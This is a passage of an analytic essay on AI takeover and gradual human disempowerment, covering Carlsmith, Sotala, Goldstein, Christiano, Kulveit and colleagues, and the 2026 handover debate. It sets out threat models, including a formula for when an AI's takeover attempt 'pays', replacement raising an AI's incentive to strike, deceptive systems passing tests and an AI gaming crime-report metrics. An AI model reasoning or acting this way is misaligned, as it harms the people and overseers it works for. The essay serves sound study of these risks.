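But if the risk started at 1% and halved every year, the total would never exceed 2%, however long people kept building. In the comments, one of the two authors accepted that risk might fall fast enough for humanity never to need a permanently safe state, and called this a weakness of the post.

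The risk could fall because the capability needed for a takeover rises as defences improve, as one of their commenters objected. Imagine that an AI would have to be 100 times as capable as today's best system to defeat today's defences. If AI became ten times as capable each year and the defences never changed, it would get there in two years. If the defences became five times as strong each year, it would take

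ln(100) ÷ ln(10/5) ≈ 6.6 years

and if they also became ten times as strong each year, it would never get there. These numbers are invented, and nobody has a unit that measures both attack and defence. They do show that "developers will keep building" is not enough for the conclusion. AI also has to improve faster than the defences against it.

The author who replied to the commenter expected that. In that case, defences could keep pace only if AI systems did much of the defending. The author thought the dispute depended on whether people can use AI to supervise other AI that is more capable than they are, and said nobody yet knows exactly how to make the proposed methods work well enough.

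### From one person to all of humanity

The longer AI stays more capable than any individual but less capable than organised humanity, the more time people have to improve their defences. During that period a hostile system could do harm but would probably lose, and people could learn from the attempt. If a new law or a new kind of physical defence takes three years to put in place, a ten-year period leaves time for three rounds of correction, while a one-year period leaves time for none.

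Another commenter thought Grace had given good reasons to expect things to go well if progress is slow, and that Jenner and Treutlein had not refuted those reasons. One of the two replied that they had not read Grace as making that argument, and that slow progress might not help much anyway, because a deceptive system can pass every test over ten years as well as over one.

The interval could be short for some kinds of work and long for others. By the standard of Genewein and colleagues, a superintelligence does about 300,000 person-years of expert work in a single year. Suppose that a company can afford to run only one AI system that works as well as a top expert. If the amount of work were all that mattered, and the company's effective computing power grew tenfold a year, it would reach 300,000 experts' worth after

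log10(300,000) ≈ 5.5 years

But a company would start with a great many copies, since, as Karnofsky's numbers argument implies, it could run them as soon as it had trained the first. For work that divides easily, there might therefore be hardly any interval. The interval would be longer for work that depends on better ideas or close cooperation, which more copies do not automatically supply.

Grace doubts that AI will move quickly through this range, and she responds to two common arguments that it will. The first is that AI will improve AI in a feedback loop. She replies that technology already helps to improve technology without any explosion, and she expects AI's contribution to AI research to look much the same. The second is that humans achieve vastly more than other apes with only slightly different brains, so a small step beyond the human level might also have enormous effects. Grace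 replies that the small differences may be the ones that help people communicate, which would tell us little about the next step for AI. Even if some powerful mental improvement did separate humans from chimpanzees, AI researchers might come across it well before or well after their systems reach human level.

Genewein and colleagues are less willing to rule out an explosion. They describe several ways in which capability could respond to computing power that grows exponentially. If each further gain in capability takes ten times as much computing power as the last, capability rises in a straight line. If capability is proportional to computing power, it grows exponentially too. And if better AI also speeds up the research, the growth rate itself can rise. For example, capability might double in 12 months, then in six, then in three. Since

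12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 24 months

it would on paper become infinite within two years. Nothing physical does that. Genewein and colleagues expect obstacles to slow the growth long before then and bend it into an S-shaped curve, but they say nobody knows where the bend comes for automated AI research. If it comes well above the level of organised humanity, it is too late to help.

AI has moved through the range of human ability at very different speeds. Chess programs took about four decades to get from amateur to world-champion level. The Metaculus bots went from far behind professional forecasters to level with them in little more than a year. Neither case is much evidence about the further step from the level of the best people to that of organised humanity, for which there are few measurements.

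The best current evidence on the feedback loop comes from the AI companies, and it is mixed. Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, a finding from its safety report on one of its models, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reports that AI was writing most of the company's production code, yet an internal index of capability had kept rising at a steady rate. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

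The following month, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to say something different when he told an interviewer that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The News International described the interview in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses "recursive self-improvement" for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug the next model, though the phrase usually suggests a machine rewriting itself.

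With that meaning, both statements could be true. If improvements get 30% harder to find each year, and AI makes researchers 30% more productive each year, progress stays steady. In that case AI is a major factor, because progress would have slowed without it. Kavukcuoglu may also have been talking about very recent work that the October figures did not include, and a chief executive has commercial reasons to sound impressed.

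METR's study of Anthropic found a speed-up to 1.9 times the historical rate on clearly defined tasks. If AI would have taken six years at the old rate to go from matching one person to matching organised humanity, it would take a little over three at the new one. That is a serious loss of time, but far from an explosion. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the leading models' efficiency at choosing experiments has recently doubled every three months, which is more worrying because people still mostly do that part of research themselves. Grace's scepticism has held up against the strongest predictions, that AI would go from human level to superintelligence within minutes or days, but less well against the prediction that AI would noticeably shorten the time people have.

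### Catastrophic damage without control

The AI safety researcher Kaj Sotala thinks an AI could cause a catastrophe without the outright win considered so far. His book chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* objects that earlier work dealt only with superintelligent AI, although some dangerous abilities could appear at any point before superintelligence. "Disjunctive" means that there are several routes to disaster, any one of which would be enough.

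Sotala's *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018) summarises the chapter in which he introduced the term "major strategic advantage". He calls a risk catastrophic if it might seriously damage human well-being around the world and kill ten million people or more. The difference between a major and a decisive advantage is clearest if an AI launches an attack that destroys both humanity and itself, because the AI causes a catastrophe without ever achieving the dominance that a decisive advantage would give it.

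An AI could gain a major advantage from a few "crucial capabilities" while being mediocre at everything else. Sotala focuses on biological warfare, cyberwarfare and social manipulation. How good the AI would have to be depends on the world's defences at the time, so there is no fixed threshold. Sotala also observes that whoever has authority over a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war without superhuman intelligence, so a position of power can substitute for ability.

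Damage is easier than control because an attacker needs only one success to do damage. Suppose that a country has five independent defences and an AI has an even chance of getting past each. Its chance of getting past at least one is

1 − 0.5^5 ≈ 97%

while its chance of getting past all five is 0.5^5, or about 3%. Real defences are not independent, since an AI that can defeat one is probably good at defeating others, so the true gap would be smaller. An AI that wants control also has to keep its own electricity and chip factories running.

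The AI therefore has little motive to cause destruction for its own sake. Mass death without the AI gaining control is more likely to come from an attempt that goes wrong, a threat the AI has to carry out, or people using AI as a weapon. Such a catastrophe might still lead to a loss of control later. Sotala suggests that a lesser catastrophe could weaken institutions and make long-term planning harder, so that the next AI project to go wrong does even more damage.

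In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, separates damage from control within a single argument. The argument has six premises about what will happen by 2070, and he gives each one a rough probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that is capable, makes plans and understands the uses of power | 65% |
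| People have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% |
| It is much harder to build such AI so that it never seeks unintended power than to build AI that does but still looks attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power in ways that do great harm, say more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until AI has permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

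Multiplying all six gives about 5%, his estimate in 2021. By May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. The product of the first four is about 14%, so on his original figures AI is more than twice as likely to do a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power as to disempower humanity.

Carlsmith's premises concern "capable" systems, which he defines as those that outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy, engineering or persuasion. The premises do not include superintelligence. He puts less weight than other writers on sudden leaps in capability or on one actor dominating the world, and his fifth premise counts the power of all misaligned systems together. Humanity could lose control through many failures, none of them enough alone.

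Grace's objection about individuals and societies applies to this definition, and Carlsmith partly concedes it. He accepts in a footnote that the most powerful human actors are groups equipped with technology, not individuals, and that a full case for caution may depend on AI taking over more kinds of thinking than his definition requires. He adds that AI systems could also form groups and invent technology. Because his definition sets a low bar for capability, most of the dispute about organised humanity falls under the fifth premise, and the 40% he gives that premise is only his judgment.

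He does give a reason to think that damage from AI could grow into something worse. An AI seeking power would work against the people trying to contain it, and would change its methods when theirs began to succeed. The damage from a plane crash or nuclear meltdown is terrible but passive. Radioactive contamination, for example, is hard to clean up, but it doesn't adapt to the cleanup.

### When an attempt pays

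An AI that could do great damage, or even take over, might still choose not to try. A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Let W be the value to the AI of a successful takeover, L the value of a failed attempt, C the value of continuing to cooperate with people, and p the chance of success. Trying is better than cooperating when

p × W + (1 − p) × L > C

which is the same as

p > (C − L) ÷ (W − L)

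| Value of success (W) | Value of failure (L) | Value of cooperating (C) | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 30 | 30% |
| 100 | 0 | 90 | 90% |
| 100 | 25 | 30 | about 7% |

The AI in the second row already gets most of what it wants, so it should attack only if it is nearly certain to win. The one in the third row gets little from cooperating and would be only slightly worse off if it failed, so it should attack even if its chance of winning is only about one in fourteen. All three could have the same abilities, so no single level of capability marks the point at which an AI would attempt a takeover. The first to try may be the one with the least to lose, even if others are more capable.

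Cooperation is also worth less to an AI that doesn't expect it to last. Take the first row again, but suppose the AI sees an 80% chance that its developers will soon replace it, which would leave it with only 5. Cooperating is then worth

0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 5 = 10

and the chance of success it needs falls from 30% to 10%. Rivals can have the same effect. Sotala imagines two AI systems that could each take over if they prepared for long enough. The longer either waits, the more likely the other is to move first, so both have a reason to act early, even at poor odds. In a scenario he calls "the wars of the desperate AIs", many such systems attack knowing that they will probably fail, and some do catastrophic damage before people contain them. An early attempt may also have a smaller aim than ruling the world. A system might only want enough independence to survive a takeover by a stronger one.

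People can influence these values as well as the chance of success. In the third row, making failure as bad as possible for the AI lowers L from 25 to 0 and raises the chance of success it needs from 7% to 30%. Leaving L at 25 and doubling the value of cooperation from 30 to 60 raises that chance to 47%. A credible promise may therefore deter a takeover more than a threat would, particularly since people can make failure only so much worse than replacement.

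### Is taking over worth the cost?

Grace thinks that most goals give an AI no good reason to attempt a takeover. Controlling the universe would probably help her find good romance, for example, but control is "super duper duper expensive and hard" to get. She finds the idea of taking over laughable for almost any human goal. She accepts that a takeover is probably easier for an AI, but asks whether it is so much easier that it becomes obviously the best move. She imagines superintelligent systems that try to maximise Amazon's market share within broadly legal limits. In this scenario, people buy an incredible amount of stuff and wonder whether it is too much, but murdering everyone never looks like the best strategy.

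Her point fits into the formula as a cost, k, that the AI pays whether it wins or loses:

p > (C − L + k) ÷ (W − L)

If cooperating is worth 90, failure is worth 0 and the attempt uses up 10, the AI needs more than a 100% chance of success, so it should not attack even if it is certain to win. Grace is right about any AI whose goal people can largely satisfy, or that would use up most of the gain in the attempt.

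Her argument is weaker for goals that have no natural limit. If an AI wants as much as possible of some resource, everything it could get by trading with people might be worth 1 on a scale where the whole universe is worth 100. If attacking would lose it nothing beyond those gains from trade, it should attack whenever its chance of success is above 1%. Wanting quick results does not necessarily make an AI safe either. Jenner and Treutlein think a capable enough system could take over in less than a year, which might make a takeover the best way to achieve a goal only a few years away.

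A takeover also becomes easier as AI becomes more capable, which weakens Grace's argument. A somewhat superhuman system would need years of secret preparation and a lot of luck, while one far more capable than organised humanity might take over easily. Grace doesn't estimate how capable a system would have to be for a takeover to be worth attempting. One reader of her essay added that even if most powerful systems had no motive to take over, a single one that did could be enough. This is true only if that system could defeat the others, which would have their own reasons to stop it.

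### Attacks that should not happen

The formula describes an AI that knows its chances and acts on them sensibly. Real systems may do neither. Suppose that 100 separately trained systems each need a 30% chance to make an attack worthwhile, and that each really has a 5% chance. None should try. But if each has a 2% risk of overestimating its chances badly enough, the probability that at least one attacks is

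1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%

The attack would almost certainly fail, but it could still kill a great many people. The systems that attack would tend to be those that had made the largest mistakes.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies a standard model from the study of war to AI systems with roughly human-level power. He leaves out much stronger systems because they would not bargain with humans, just as people do not bargain with ants. The model has two sides competing for a pot of resources, part of which a war would destroy. If each side has a 50% chance of winning and war destroys 20% of the pot, each can expect 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%, of the original pot from fighting. Any peaceful deal that gives each side more than 40% is better for both, so in the model there is always a deal that both sides would prefer to war.

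But if each side believes it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects to get 56% of the pot from war. Together they want 112%, so no deal can satisfy both. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are unusually likely between people and AI because there are no past wars between them to learn from, AI capabilities are hard to measure, and either side may bluff. Many people may also assume AI will always be docile, which amounts to putting their own chance of winning at 100%.

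Peace can break down even when both sides know the odds of winning a war, if those odds are changing. Suppose AI has a 30% chance of winning today but will have an 80% chance in a few years, and war would destroy a fifth of what the two sides are fighting over. People who fight now can expect 0.7 × 0.8, or 56% of the total. If they wait, the AI can demand at least the 64% it would then expect from war, which leaves them at most 36%. They therefore have a reason to attack now, perhaps by switching the AI off. An AI that expects this attack has a reason to strike first, although it will probably lose. Rapid progress is therefore dangerous in Goldstein's model even if it stops well short of superintelligence, and he recommends capping increases in AI capabilities as well as measuring them better.

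Goldstein also worries that such a war could become total even if both sides would prefer to limit it. Human enemies have often limited their wars by respecting obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or the difference between soldiers and civilians. But AI systems may have no cities, territory or civilians that humans could spare in return for the AIs sparing theirs.

These remedies assume an AI that weighs what it could gain or lose by attacking. The model in the Hugging Face incident had no apparent plan to gain power, and a more capable system that behaved the same way could do enormous damage without weighing W, L or C. Better offers and harsher penalties would not deter it, so people would have to rely on limiting what it could access.

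## Losing control without any takeover

Restricting an AI system's access helps defend against a system that attacks, but it helps less against systems that people find useful and keep giving more work to. When a commenter doubted that AI systems would conspire against humanity, either Jenner or Treutlein replied that there was a more robust worry, in which AI systems might kill nobody and break no laws that anyone noticed. Humans would own the whole economy on paper but find it harder and harder to get what they wanted.

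### Getting what people can measure

That worry comes from the first part of Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019). In one of its several examples, a campaigner can persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying many messages and keeping the ones that work. Helping Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is much harder, because no quick measurement shows whether the help succeeded.

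| Easy to measure | Hard to measure |
|---|---|
| Persuading someone | Helping them find out what is true |
| Raising reported life satisfaction | Helping people live good lives |
| Reducing reported crime | Preventing crime |
| Increasing wealth on paper | Increasing real control over resources |

Machine learning can try a huge number of strategies and keep those that score well, so Christiano expects it to help much more with the goals on the left. As a hypothetical example, suppose that a town has 1,000 burglaries a year and victims report half of them. If an AI system advising the police prevents 100 burglaries, reports fall from 500 to 450. If it instead makes the report form so tedious that only a quarter of victims finish it, reports fall to 250. Even if burglars notice and commit 1,200 burglaries, there are only

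1,200 × 0.25 = 300

reports. A system that earns rewards for reducing reports would choose the tedious form, without wanting power or bearing anyone ill will.

Christiano expects people to correct such problems for a while by choosing better measures and banning manipulation. Eventually the system becomes too complex for people to reason about, and they have to leave the corrections to AI, which also pursues something measurable. Investors still "own" profitable companies, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking their money is having the effect they want. People do get richer for a time, so there may never be a point when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. Christiano calls this scenario "going out with a whimper". The second part of his essay is about AI systems that seek influence for themselves, which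 is closer to a takeover.

The mechanism is familiar from human institutions, but nobody has shown that corrections must eventually fail. Corrections are most likely to work where people experience the results directly. Burglary victims know that someone has robbed them, even if the crime statistics are wrong. An investor misled by a report about a distant company, or a voter misled by a summary of a law, may never find out.

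### Why institutions serve people at all

Christiano presents his scenario as a result of failing to build AI that tries to do what its users want. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that building such AI would not be enough, because people could lose control even if every system did the particular job it was given.

They start by asking why economies, cultures and states serve human interests as well as they do. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They think the bigger reason is that these institutions cannot function without human work and cooperation. This dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been able to do without people.

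Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and for over a century about 60% of output has gone to pay for labour. A customer can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and can afford it mainly because somebody pays for the customer's own work. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved to others. A calculator does arithmetic, but a person decides what to calculate. If AI can do both, most of the money no longer goes to workers.

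In the milder of two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live comfortably on investments or government payments but make a shrinking share of economic decisions. In the more severe one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities. Rising wages would not rule out either outcome. In a simplified model in the paper, wages grow during the early years of automation and then collapse before AI can do every task.

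Culture depends on people to hold ideas and pass them on, so an ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them. If AI systems also write, recommend and repeat ideas, a harmful one could outlast the people it harmed. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile, occasionally hostile personality called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it online, the posts became training data, and other companies' models could later adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little damage, but it spread partly because machines could reproduce it easily.

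States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Soldiers and officials can also refuse orders, which limits what even a dictator can do. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and so can be less responsive to their citizens. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies and relied on automated police would need its citizens' consent even less. Elections might continue, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law meant.

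Rentier states are the best evidence for this part of the argument, because they show what can happen when a government depends less on its people. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive at least a partial loss of the dependence that helped create them.

### How a loss in one place becomes a loss in another

People who lost influence over the economy might hope to use the state to get it back. Kulveit and colleagues reply that one institution's influence over another can work against people as easily as for them. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape laws and public attitudes.

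Even a successful remedy can move the problem elsewhere. Suppose that a government taxes AI companies and gives every citizen an income. Citizens no longer need wages, but they have lost their economic influence over the government, which no longer needs their taxes and can threaten to stop the payments. Similarly, a government that can protect people from manipulative AI content can also decide what they read.

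How far such losses spread depends on how strong the connections are. Imagine that people's influence over the economy and over the state can each be scored out of 100, and that each point they lose over one costs them half a point over the other. An initial loss of 10 points over the economy costs 5 over the state, which costs another 2.5 over the economy, and so on. The total loss over the economy is

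10 + 2.5 + 0.625 + … ≈ 13.3 points

which is serious but limited. If each point lost over one cost a full point over the other, the losses would continue until people had no influence left. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to expect some spillover, but they do not estimate its strength, and their conclusion that the loss would be effectively irreversible depends on it.

### What the argument requires

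The argument requires AI to become cheaper or better than people at most work, including making decisions. It does not require a sudden leap in ability, a conspiracy among AI systems or a decisive advantage over humanity. If important jobs still required people, institutions would have a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi doubt that even artificial general intelligence promises a truly "post-human bureaucracy". If they are right, governments would still need human officials.

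The argument also needs competition to punish anyone who keeps humans in charge. Suppose that two companies start out the same size. One waits for human approval of its major decisions and grows by 3% a year, while the other leaves them to AI and grows by 8%. After 20 years the second is

(1.08 ÷ 1.03)^20 ≈ 2.6

times as large as the first, and after 50 years nearly 11 times. No manager has to want humans to lose control, because the companies that keep humans in charge simply become a smaller part of the economy.

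A law that required human approval everywhere would remove this penalty, at least within one country. Kulveit and colleagues support such rules but expect them to be mostly stopgaps. The more the rules cost, the greater the incentive to evade them, and countries that refused to adopt them might become the most powerful. Companies and workers may also stop investing in human skills that they expect AI to replace, which would make it harder for people to take the work back.

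### Who owns what AI earns?

Grace's point that an AI system's earnings may go to its human owners is also an objection to this argument, and a critic develops it in detail in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they earn wages, developers can quickly build more computers to run more AI workers, and the competition could push wages down to the cost of running a system. If wages stay high anyway, governments can tax them at more than 50% and give the money to people. The critic also sees no reason why competition should lead AI systems to own property, since owners can compete just as well by letting an unsupervised AI make as much money as possible for them.

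Most people own little capital, so this would do little to protect them. The critic expects extreme inequality and thinks there is a real danger that ordinary citizens will lose power, but disputes the further claim that *everyone* will, including the heads of governments and AI companies. The critic guesses that, if developers solve technical alignment, such a universal loss of power is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power among humans or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Rentier states fit the critic's view better than that of Kulveit and colleagues, because citizens in these states lose influence while rulers generally keep it.

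Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital does not preserve power when technology changes quickly. England's landed aristocracy entered the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. This is a fair warning to anyone who owns the wrong assets. But the aristocrats lost to other humans, and a modern investor can buy shares in a new industry if its companies sell them to the public.

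Christiano's example of misled investors is a more serious problem for the objection, because the investors keep their shares and still lose control. One reader of *Gradual Disempowerment* replied that shareholders already have little idea what their companies are doing, yet companies mostly serve them well. That is true, but shareholders today rely on human auditors, journalists and courts to catch managers who cheat. If AI took over those jobs too, shareholders would depend on the honesty of the AI systems checking the managers.

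Ownership can be a legal safeguard as well. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes companies that AI systems would run and humans would own, and answers the objection that these would hasten gradual disempowerment. It argues that the returns from automating human labour will go somewhere whether or not such companies exist. A human owner also has a reason to stop an AI from spending the company's assets on its own aims, though this helps only if the owner can tell when the AI is doing so.

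### People already live among stronger institutions

The commenter under Jenner and Treutlein's post wasn't sure that such a future would be worse than the present. People already deal with large companies and states that are smarter than they are and sometimes trick or exploit them. The commenter had occasionally bought a bad product because of clever marketing, but still much preferred a modern economy to the Stone Age, when people had more direct control over their lives.

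One of the two replied that pursuing imperfect measures such as profit has made people better off so far, but that pursuing them much harder could start to make people worse off. AI might also supply honest product reviews and protection from manipulative advertising, and neither side claimed to know whether such benefits would outweigh the harms. Kulveit and colleagues would add that today's companies and states outmatch individual people but still depend on them as workers, customers and soldiers. The commenter's comfortable life is therefore weak evidence about how people would fare under institutions that could do without them.

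The two sides also disagree about what would count as a catastrophe. The commenter accepted that much value could be lost if people became powerless, even if they lived better than in 2022. For someone who cares mainly about the enormous number of good lives that might exist in the future, a comfortable but powerless humanity could be nearly as great a loss as extinction, while someone who cares more about the people alive at the time would consider extinction far worse.

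### Would people notice and resist?

Gradual change gives people time to respond. The critic thinks this makes the problem less urgent than a sudden takeover, because people will understand the problem better once it starts and will have powerful AI to help them. A few dozen people control the leading states and AI companies. If their AI assistants were truthful, these people would learn that they were about to lose power, and the critic expects they could coordinate to prevent it.

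The critic compares their position to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by cheating once but both do better by cooperating over time. Suppose that two rivals each earn 3 a year if both keep humans in charge and 1 a year if neither does. If only one of them removes its human overseers, it earns 4 that year and the other earns nothing. In a single year, each does better by removing them. But if one cheats, the other can stop cooperating for good. If the contest has a chance d of continuing after each year, cooperation pays when

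3 ÷ (1 − d) ≥ 4 + d ÷ (1 − d)

which means that d must be at least one third. So cooperation can be stable even between selfish rivals. The calculation fails if neither can see what the other is doing, or if a single year's advantage lets the cheat win permanently.

AI assistants could also help if they were "corrigible", meaning roughly that they let people understand, correct and redirect them. One commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* argues that corrigibility in a strong sense would solve this problem. But an assistant's warnings only help people who want to hear them. The critic tried to construct the best case for gradual disempowerment and found it more convincing than expected. In that case, about 20 companies compete to build the most advanced AI, and hundreds more turn it into products. Many customers prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant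 risks. Some people still use truthful systems, but others dismiss those systems' warnings as attacks. The truth-seekers also control a shrinking share of resources because they deploy less AI.

The change may not stay gradual either. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models an economy in which companies sometimes reduce their human workforce smoothly as AI improves. But if the economy has already split into all-human and all-AI companies, a small improvement in AI can wipe out all the all-human ones at once. Unemployment might therefore rise slowly and then jump. A government that judged the danger from the slow phase would have less time to respond than it expected.

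Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts the scenario for a different reason. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse, and none that would slow the process. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, so he finds it implausible that a society would slide into catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's comparison of technology to an open door, which people still have to decide to walk through.

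This is a good criticism of any forecast of smooth decline, though Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance and how AI-powered policing might defeat it. Jedlička himself expects anticipation of advanced AI to cause major social conflict, perhaps before the technology arrives. The criticism is less reassuring than it first seems because, although conflict could stop companies from replacing people, it could also push governments to automate their armies faster.

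### Handing over decisions on purpose

People might also give up control knowingly, because they think AI would use it better. The critic says that humans are selfish, close-minded and incompetent, and that refusing to hand control to well-aligned AI could be "a grave mistake". In November 2026 the heads of AI companies began arguing about this in public.

Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems. She cited the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who told an interviewer in February that when lives or safety were at stake, people would "really want to turn it over" to AI. He also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Supporters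 of handing over authority compare it to self-driving cars, arguing that once the cars are demonstrably safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive much less.

Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). The year before, he had worried that "without a drop of malevolence from anyone, society can just veer off" in a strange direction (The Washington Times, 2025).

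Amodei said it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or ...". He accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" for talking about human control while building much the same products. Anthropic said it trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times (2026) noted in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks on the subject. Williams (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that other Anthropic leaders have supported a handover more explicitly.

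Amodei's main defence was to distinguish AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. The distinction is clear for any one task, but it doesn't address Kulveit and colleagues' argument about what happens when people hand over most tasks for good reasons. A society could leave its medicine, policing, investment and legal drafting to AI without voting to let AI govern. Amodei did accept that automation may sometimes need to slow down or stop, for example if it threatens severe job losses or if AI builds its successors without enough human supervision.

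People's ability to take decisions back from AI may matter more than who makes those decisions today. A hospital that lets AI prescribe drugs can return the job to doctors as long as it still trains doctors who can do it. If it stops training them because the AI is better, it may have no way to return to human judgment twenty years later, even if everyone there wants to.

Some people in the AI industry expect humanity to hand control to AI, though they don't want it to. In a lecture reported in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, called this the industry's "silent consensus" and urged his audience to reject it. "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable," he said. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an unnamed employee of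 a large AI company who did not prefer rule by AI but could not "see any other option for where humanity will go" once superintelligence exists. This belief can help bring about the handover, because people who think they have no choice have little reason to look for one.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Such limits would address the first condition of the gradual argument, that AI becomes better than people at most work, if companies and countries could agree on them and keep to them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, doubts that the companies have a workable plan. He thinks most of their leaders know that a handover is deeply unpopular and a bad solution, but have nothing better to offer. He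 considers every alternative he knows of at least as bad, except not building superintelligence.
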